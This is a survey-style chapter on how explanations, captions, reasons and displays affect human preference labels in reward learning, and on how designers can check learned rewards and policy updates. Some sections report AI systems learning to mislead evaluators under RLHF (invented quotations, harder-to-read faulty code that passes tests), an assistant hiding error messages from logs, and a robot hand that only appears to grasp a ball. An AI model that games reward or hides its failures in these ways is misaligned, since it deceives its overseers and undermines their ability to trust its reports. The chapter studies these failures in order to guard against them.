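A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't display partial return or regret, but can still display facts about the two paths. For the pair near the goal, displaying "two coins collected" and "no coins collected" would draw attention to what happened within the paths, which suits an algorithm that assumes partial return. Displaying "eight moves left" and "two moves left" would draw attention to what comes next, which suits an algorithm that assumes regret. If the designer displays both, the labeller decides how much each fact matters. Any of these displays could mislead labellers by making one fact seem more important than it is.

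Labellers may not follow a score they are shown. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study where five volunteers saw each segment's total reward above its animation, to help with close calls. In comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The study had no group that chose without seeing the totals, so the effect of showing them is unknown.

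Designers also have to choose how much behaviour to show. If both paths continued to the goal by the best route, A would earn 41 in total and B 45, so B would be better by 4 under either preference model. Comparing complete trips therefore removes the disagreement between partial return and regret when the paths start in the same place and nothing is random. But the labeller would have to watch 16 moves instead of six, and it would be harder for the algorithm to infer which moves had decided the answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trips despite these drawbacks, but its labellers are simulated, so longer trips don't tire them.

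If the display names a feature, the designer has to decide when to stop naming it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention as the robot becomes more certain about that feature, but they leave the timing to future work. They also note that changing the instruction partway through might make the task harder again. The algorithm would need a record of which instruction applied to each label so that it could use the right values of β.

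A designer could also include a few unguided comparisons from the start and keep them out of the training data. If the learned reward got worse at predicting these answers while getting better at predicting the guided ones, it would probably be giving too much weight to the named feature and too little to the others. The designer should then go back to asking labellers to judge the behaviours as a whole.

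## How explanations can bias preference labels

When a robot names a feature, labellers know where to look but still judge the behaviour themselves. Many explanations also give a reason to prefer one behaviour, and labellers may accept that reason without checking it. If an explanation misleads most labellers in the same direction, the algorithm learns the wrong reward, and collecting more labels does not correct the error.

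### Why bias is worse than carelessness

Suppose two delivery vehicles take different paths from the same start to the same goal. Path A makes two extra moves to avoid a sheep that was never in danger, and it crosses one coin on the way, so it scores 1 less than path B. Under the usual preference model, a careful labeller chooses path A with probability logistic(−1), or 0.27.

A careless labeller who tosses a coin for half the pairs chooses path A with probability 0.38. If a caption praising path A for keeping a safe distance sways labellers as much as 2 extra points of reward would, they choose path A with probability logistic(−1 + 2), or 0.73.

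| Labellers | Chance of choosing path A | Fitted score difference | Chance that two of them agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.27 | −1 | 0.61 |
| Careless on half the pairs | 0.38 | −0.5 | 0.53 |
| Swayed by the caption | 0.73 | +1 | 0.61 |

Carelessness makes the difference look smaller but leaves path B ahead, whereas the caption reverses the order. With 100 labels from people who read the caption, the 95% interval for the fitted difference is about 0.6 to 1.4. With 10,000, it narrows to 0.96 to 1.04, so the estimate becomes much more precise but still has the wrong sign. Agreement rates between labellers would not reveal this error, because people swayed by the caption agree exactly as often as careful people do.

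Captions do this damage only if they consistently favour one kind of behaviour. If half the labellers saw path A praised and half saw path B praised, they would choose path A 39% of the time on average, about as often as careless labellers. But captions written by a program are likely to favour the same kind of behaviour consistently, such as caution, and a policy trained on the labels would then learn to make needless detours.

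### Labelling with the model's reasons in view

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested what happens when labellers see why the model they are training makes its predictions. In active learning, an algorithm asks people to label the cases it is least sure about. In this study, 36 online workers judged from census details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. A third saw only the person's details, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five details that influenced it most. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a model that had barely begun to learn and 20 for one that had learned from about 200 labels.

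The chart helped people who had done well in a practice round and hurt those who had done badly, compared with showing the prediction alone. The weaker group agreed with the model's wrong predictions more often (p = 0.05). Designers should worry about this anchoring because it affected the people who most needed help.

The chart also made trust more accurate. The early models were right about 65% of the time after the 20 labels, and the later ones about 80%. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the chart rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 and the later one at 2.99, while people who saw only the details rated the early model at 3.14. So the same explanation can make people's trust in a model more accurate and still worsen their labels on individual cases. The chart increased mental workload only among people with some experience of AI, who may have studied it more closely.

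None of this significantly changed the trained models' accuracy. But with 12 people per group and 20 new labels per model, the study could have missed a sizeable effect.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, had already warned that a model's early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and draw attention to irrelevant details. They suggested showing explanations only after some initial rounds. That would protect the first labels, but Ghai and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, because people also learn from bad early explanations that the model is still poor.

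### Arguments written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how such arguments affect ratings of everyday common sense, which people can judge without expert help, in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 questions from two benchmarks, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and selected the right answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated the answers one at a time from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings. Ratings without arguments came from an earlier study of the same questions.

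| Argument shown | Social: right answers | Social: wrong answers | General: right answers | General: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that the second effect arises because arguing for something obvious implies that it is open to doubt. Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of right answers by more than a point.

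For preference labels, the gap between the average ratings of the right and wrong answers matters most. On the social questions, this gap was about 1.8 points without arguments and 1.0 when each answer came with an argument in its favour. It was also about 1.0 when raters saw both sides. If raters saw the argument against the right answer and the argument for the wrong one, the right answer would average 2.7 and the wrong one 2.8, so the gap would disappear. This comparison is indirect because each person rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

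*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used a more subjective task than common-sense questions, which have fairly clear answers. In the study, 124 people labelled news snippets as left, centre or right. After labelling each snippet, they saw GPT-4's label with either a one-sentence or three-point explanation, then labelled it again. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched how the publisher is usually classified. The odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with the longer explanation.

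The longer explanation may not account for all of the increase in confidence. People saw it together with a label, and for 8 of the 60 articles that label differed from the one shown with the short explanation. There was also no group that only took a second look, which might have raised confidence by itself. A suggested label alone can make people more confident. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran an experiment with 350 annotators in which they gave people labels suggested by language models, without explanations. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

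Explanations can also improve answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They got 72.5% right when they saw its reasoning, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its answer. With the reasoning, they also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, more than with any other kind of help. One plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, whereas an argument that a glass might bounce depends on circumstances that aren't given in the question.

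Checking is harder for questions of fact. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to adopt a language model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model's answer was wrong and came with an explanation but no sources, only 17.2% of people's answers were correct. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade outlet iStart, reports a similar pattern among people screening entries to a social-impact competition. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions, while written explanations made them follow the recommendations more often without deciding better.

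These experiments do not isolate the harm done by a false explanation, because the recommended answer or the side of the argument changed too. In a study with 200 people, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of explanations (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%), and noted that nobody had tested the effect of correctness on understanding at controlled levels before. But the study measured how well participants understood an AI that classified artificial time series, not how they labelled behaviour. A test for labellers could show everyone the same two paths with captions of equal length and tone, some true and some false. If the paths came from a game whose reward the researchers knew, they could measure the damage to both the labels and the learned reward.

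### When training rewards persuasion

The explanations discussed so far stayed the same while people labelled. If a model writes its own explanations and is rewarded for human approval, it can also learn which explanations win approval. In an earlier example, training on people's preferences between explanations did little to help readers decide correctly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this by having people evaluate language models before and after training on rewards meant to resemble human approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators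 earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, people's judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models hardly got better at the tasks. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators took about as long as before and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, the models improved and their mistakes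 misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regarded the limited information as part of the design, but the original paper does not mention it.

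Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they used the new model but kept the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, though it did not fall as reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems.

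Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique does not change that. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces such models. The experiment is better evidence about training that cannot check whether an answer is true, so the reward depends on how the answer sounds. The same conditions arise when labellers cannot see what an agent did.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

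Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an algorithm learns from such labellers. They assume that people fill the gaps with their own beliefs and compare the rewards they expect:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(expected reward of A, given what the labeller saw − expected reward of B, given what the labeller saw)

In one of their examples, a software assistant installs a program and can hide error messages from the log the labeller reads. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A labeller who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

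The labeller therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one with probability logistic(−0.6 + 5), or 0.99. If the labeller could see everything, the probability would be logistic(−6 + 5), or 0.27. The assistant learns to hide its errors, although nobody wanted it to. This would change only if the labeller believed that more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that gains by making people overestimate it. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and suspicious labellers assume that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to fill the log with details they would rather not read. They call this overjustification, where a policy gives up real reward to stop people underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if what labellers see depends only on what happened, a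 policy that looks best to them without being best must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more would not solve the problem.

An explanation can cause either fault by changing what labellers believe. The caption "installed without problems" beside an empty log would make a hidden failure look even better. A caption that accurately reported the hidden error would remove the advantage of hiding it.

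### Giving credit to what labellers thought they saw

An algorithm with accurate information about labellers' beliefs could interpret their answers correctly. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated labellers in four small versions of the software example. The ordinary method failed in all four, while the method that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three, once by luck. This method can fail because the labels may lack information it needs. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so only an average value for the two cases can be inferred from the labels.

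The method also needs the labeller's probability for every possible course of events, which nobody could supply for a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes describing beliefs by a few features instead. It recalls a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved.

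An ordinary algorithm learns from this approval that holding the hand in front of the ball is good. Lang and Forré would have it calculate the labeller's score from what the labeller believed:

score = Σ wᵢbᵢ, added up over all features i

Here wᵢ is how much the labeller values feature i, and bᵢ is how strongly the labeller believes it was present. If b is 1 for "ball grasped", the approval raises the value of grasping, as the labeller intended. Merker and colleagues used attention weights as a related correction for guided comparisons, but those weights describe which features people considered rather than what they thought had happened.

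This works only if beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If labellers thought the hand had grasped the ball every time it came near, their answers could not show whether they valued grasping or nearness. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to help estimate people's beliefs, but they have not tested their theory on labellers.

### Protecting the labels

The simplest safeguard is to ask for a label before showing the explanation, as Wang and colleagues did, and to ask again afterwards. The designer can train on the first labels and use the second to see what the explanation changed. Asking twice takes more time per pair, and training on the first labels gives up any real help the explanation offers. If labellers often miss something important, the designer may prefer to train on the second labels, but only after checking that the changes are improvements.

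Blind controls provide part of that check. The designer hides the explanation for a random share of labels and compares those labels with the rest. In the example with the caption, 27 of 100 people would choose path A without the caption and 73 of 100 would choose it with the caption, a difference far too large to be chance. Smaller effects take many more labels to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, the designer needs about 1,600 labels in each group.

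A difference between the groups does not show which labels are better, so the designer can also include some deliberately wrong explanations, such as one that praises the path known to be worse. If labellers prefer the praised path, they are relying on the text instead of the behaviour. The designer can keep all labels collected with these wrong explanations out of the training data.

Tests that plant misleading explanations need close pairs as well as obvious ones. If one path is better by 5 points, an explanation that adds 2 points to the other path's perceived value still leaves labellers choosing correctly 95% of the time, so a test with only obvious pairs would make them look immune to the bias. For close pairs, the designer has to establish the right answer separately, such as by asking experts who have unlimited time and a full view of what happened.

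Showing labellers evidence instead of a verdict also helps. They can judge path A for themselves if the explanation is "two extra moves, one coin, never closer than three cells to the sheep", but calling it "the safer route" makes the judgement for them. For the robot hand, a second camera angle would have been more useful than any caption. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap labels based on a partial view with fewer, more expensive labels based on a full view, and letting labellers question the policy about what it did. The policy's answers would need checking too, because training could reward answers for being convincing.

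Facts can mislead if someone selects them to support one side. Some of the models in Wen and colleagues' study defended wrong answers with selected passages from the story. A designer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which facts to display and showing the same ones for both paths. The policy being trained should not influence that choice.

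## Collecting reasons and showing what the feedback changed

Labellers can also explain their choices to the algorithm, which otherwise has to guess what they were responding to. In several experiments, the algorithm learned better rewards when people gave reasons, although in one of them a simple penalty that used no reasons did at least as well. After the algorithm has used the feedback, someone has to judge whether the agent improved. People were better at spotting a harmful update when they saw a situation in which the old and new policies scored very differently.

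### What a label leaves out

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The labels fit a preference for red boxes as well as a preference for large ones, so the reward model may later score a small red box above a large blue one. Adding the reason "because the box is larger" would resolve the ambiguity, which more comparisons of the same kind would not do. The labeller decides what to mention here, whereas the robot built by Merker and colleagues names the feature it is unsure about.

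### Marking the decisive steps

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), labellers choose between two segments and mark the steps in both that decided their choice. In the delivery game, for example, a labeller might reject a path and mark the move that took the vehicle past a sheep. Labellers can mark steps without understanding the agent's inputs, which for a robot may be a mixture of sensor readings.

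The algorithm then compares these marks with a saliency map of the reward model. It measures how much the predicted reward at each step would change if that step's inputs changed slightly, averages this over 16 noisy copies of the segment, and adds up the results to get one number per step. Training minimises

preference error + 0.25 × mismatch with the marks + 0.23 × total sensitivity

The second term trains the model to react to the marked steps and ignore the rest. The third is a regulariser, a penalty that favours simpler solutions. It encourages the model to react to few steps and does not use the marks.

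Karalus tested this on three simulated robots that learned to walk, run or hop, with 700 comparisons and ten training runs each. A program stood in for human annotators. It chose segments by the true reward and took its marks from a policy that had already learned the task, which a designer would not normally have. With error-free labels, average performance during training was higher with marks for all three robots, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for all but the hopping robot. The robots also learned significantly faster with marks in some tests with simulated labelling mistakes. They eventually reached the same reward with or without marks.

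Karalus did not test the regulariser without the marks, so either could have produced the faster learning. A mark also shows where something important happened but not what it was. If a fence is beside the sheep, the reward model can fit the mark by responding to the fence instead of the sheep.

### Reasons against a plain regulariser

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (October 2026) tested reasons and a regulariser separately on a simulated off-road drive to a goal around obstacles. In each of 350 comparisons, a person chose a path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The paper does not give the number of labellers.

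The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The regulariser penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. Nayak and colleagues then trained policies on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. Three judges compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced each.

| Reward model trained on | Success (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Judges' approval (0.1) | Judges' approval (0.2) |
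|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regulariser | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons and the regulariser each improved on preferences alone in every column, but the regulariser gave the larger improvement. Adding reasons to the regulariser raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other, and made little difference to the judges. At both weights, though, the vehicle kept further from obstacles on average. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the regulariser is a strong alternative. It also takes much less effort, since nobody has to tick anything.

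One possible explanation is that the model predicts reasons and rewards through separate outputs. It can learn to recognise "safe clearance" without giving clearance much weight in the reward, just as a network can contain information it doesn't use to choose actions.

Hwang and colleagues make the reward depend on the reason directly. A language model turns the written reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction. The reward model represents each segment in the same space and splits its score in two:

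score = part along the direction of the reason + remainder

Training requires the first part to predict the label and the remainder to be equal for both segments. If the reason is "the cube is larger", a difference in colour should therefore not affect the choice.

They tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in the training pairs, and the test pairs swapped the colours. On the picking task, a reward model trained without reasons ranked 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding reasons as one more thing to score raised this only to 62%, while splitting the score raised it to 82%. The model still ranked 78.3% correctly when only a quarter of the training pairs came with a reason.

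A looser version, which let the rest differ as long as the reason mattered more, got only 63.3%, but it did better than the strict version in some other tests, where segments differed in several relevant ways. A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true. Wrong or incomplete reasons from people would mislead this method more than a method that treats reasons as a side task.

### Reasons from real people

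*PREDILECT* (2024) collected written reasons from online workers, who watched videos of a simulated robot moving between three people towards a star and imagined being those people. After exclusions, 40 workers remained, each making 20 comparisons. Half gave only their preferences, and the other half were also asked to explain them. GPT-4 translated each reason into features. For example, it translated "I prefer video A because of the fast speed" into high speed, judged positively. The algorithm then found the part of the video where the robot was fastest and raised the reward there.

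The policy trained with reasons levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 without them. Workers who had a preference gave a reason 61% of the time. GPT-4 identified the same features as a human reader in 86% of cases, but about 12% of the time it added a feature that the worker had not mentioned. Most of GPT-4's mistakes fitted the description of the robot's goal in its instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the designers' description rather than the workers' reasons.

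An algorithm can also learn from what people leave out. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people compared pairs of mushrooms, each with six features such as colour and smell, and described the features that mattered. The algorithm treated the others as irrelevant to that choice. It swapped them between the two mushrooms, kept the label and added the new pair to the training data.

Suppose a labeller prefers path B, which has no coins, to path A, which has two, and mentions only the sheep on path A. The algorithm adds a pair in which path B has the two coins and is still preferred. The two pairs stop the reward model from learning that coins are bad. But if people usually mention only their main reason, such pairs will teach the model that coins are worth nothing.

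In the user study, 36 people chose between mushrooms using reward functions that the researchers gave them. Twelve did only this, 12 also compared every feature, and 12 compared every feature and described what mattered. The third group's answers gave the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. The second group took significantly longer than the first, but the third group did not, which is odd because it had all the second group's questions and one more. With 12 people per group, the difference in time may reflect who was in each group rather than how demanding the questions were.

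Reasons can also be used to train language models that judge other models' answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke experts' written reasons into checklists and had the model list its own reasons before giving a verdict. The model earned a reward only if its verdict was right, and the reward was higher the better its reasons matched the checklist. Accuracy on two benchmarks was about 5 percentage points higher on average than with training on verdicts alone. A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly preferred an advertisement that kept to a 100-character limit, but it cited the emojis and the labelled layout and never checked the length. Even when a model's stated reasons match the experts', they may not be the ones it used to reach its verdict.

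### Describing what the reward model learned

Even when people give reasons for their feedback, a reward model may learn something nobody intended, so designers need to inspect it before they train a policy on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps to inspect reward models and found some that relied on incidental details of the environment. However, the maps often responded to irrelevant changes in the reward. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show a path beside an altered version, with the learned reward for each. These pairs helped a computer model, standing in for a person, predict the rewards of new paths, though not perfectly.

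*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a language model that describes in plain sentences what reward models favour when they score chatbot answers. Given a question and two scored answers, it proposes explanations such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

Another language model tests each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. For example, when the question was why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to the end of the higher-scoring one lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

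He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then to prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that had not. On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Any change in the right direction counted as a pass, however small. So if an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower a score, a completely false explanation would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

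### How a person could correct it

To look for faults, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers and, where the reward model disagreed with the human label, kept the explanations that passed both tests. For one reward model, GPT-5.5 grouped these explanations into six suspicious patterns, including a preference for padding, formal wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

They corrected the reward model with new training pairs. In each pair, a language model rewrote the answer people had rejected so that it showed one of the habits, while the preferred answer stayed the same. The reward model had to learn that the rejected answer was still worse. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and, for comparison, trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

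| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With corrective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The figures show accuracy on a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models. Ordinary pairs also produced more than half of each improvement, so the explanations account for at most about 3 points. General accuracy changed little, but fell by about a point for RM-Mistral.

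Language models did the filtering and rewriting, and He and colleagues did not test whether people can use the explanations. A person could take over deciding which habits are faults, the step that depends most on values. The longer list for RM-Mistral includes correcting false assumptions in a question, using a friendly tone and adding a confidence percentage. A designer would probably keep the first, might accept the second for some products, and could reject the third if the percentages had no basis. The designer should see each explanation alongside the edited answers and the changes in score before deciding, and could then check a sample of the corrective pairs, retrain the reward model and repeat the tests.

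The designer should also review habits that the reward model shares with the labellers. The filter proposed by He and colleagues keeps only cases where the two disagree, so it would miss a bias that came from the labels. If captions had led labellers to reward needless detours, the reward model would agree with them and the filter would discard those cases.

### Judging an update to the policy

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how to help people notice when an agent they have corrected hasn't improved, since they may assume that the next version is better. They recruited 308 people online and kept 280 after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

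The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and a goal. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these scores, took a short quiz and played three practice games.

In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play one board, then went back through its moves and entered the action they would have preferred wherever they disagreed. The system compared all their corrections so far with a set of ready-made policies and proposed the one that agreed with the most corrections. It told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Three groups then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep:

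- 62 people saw the board they had just corrected
- 76 saw a board picked at random from a set of 18
- 73 saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most

A control group of 69 people read only that the agent had been updated, and the system adopted every update automatically. These updates improved the policy on the corrected board 74% of the time, but improved its average performance over the 18 boards only 65% of the time.

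People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better than the other groups at keeping the policy with the higher average score. They outperformed the group that saw the corrected board mainly when the update made the policy worse on average, choosing correctly 72.7% of the time compared with 42.0%. The two groups did about equally well when the update helped.

Seeing the corrected board was more useful for judging the policies on that board. When the new policy was better there, people who saw the corrected board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the largest difference. But the system had chosen the update to match corrections on boards like this one, so the replay was likely to make the update look good. If an operator corrects the delivery vehicle for driving too close to a sheep, a replay on the same map shows it keeping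 its distance, but a replay on another map might show that it now refuses every road with an animal in sight.

As in the labelling experiments, the statistical tests appear to treat each choice as a separate data point, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. However, the gap on harmful updates is large.

### Delegation and satisfaction

After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or their agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the largest differences let the agent play most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02), but only marginal compared with the corrected-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078). The tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values.

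More delegation does not by itself show calibrated trust, because these participants also had better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. Better evidence comes from within the group, where those who handed over the game had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference. However, Solomon and colleagues did not compare each agent's score with what its owner would have scored. On average, participants thought they played better than their agent, and if they were right, many of those who delegated may have lost money by doing so.

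Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, so they did not show which one worked best. The averages on a seven-point scale were 4.98 for the corrected board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for the random board. People who saw the corrected board agreed significantly more that the display showed how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, but this did not help them reject harmful updates.

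### What a real system would need

The display used the true scores to find the board where the policies differed most. A real system wouldn't have these scores; if it did, it could work out which policy was better without asking anyone. It would have to choose situations in another way, such as the method behind Amitai and Amir's disagreement clips. Ranking these situations with the learned reward would be risky, because any errors in that reward that made the policy worse could also hide the damage. It would be safer to rank them by differences that anyone can observe, such as the route taken or the objects touched, and let the person judge which behaviour is better.

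Showing only one situation can also mislead people. Suppose an update gains 0.2 points on each of 17 boards and loses 2 points on an 18th. The update gains 1.4 points overall, but the display would show only the loss. A designer could show several contrasting situations and state how common each is. Solomon and colleagues suggest also replaying the corrected situation, so that people can see what effect their feedback had and what else changed.

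The updates in the study came from six policies, each fully trained with different priorities, such as a stronger aversion to lava. Replacing one with another can change behaviour in obvious ways. Retraining a network on a few corrections may cause small or rare changes, or damage a skill that nobody corrected. To find these effects, the system would need a simulator or a large collection of recorded situations, including rare and dangerous ones. It would also need to keep the old policy so that people could restore it if a fault appeared later.
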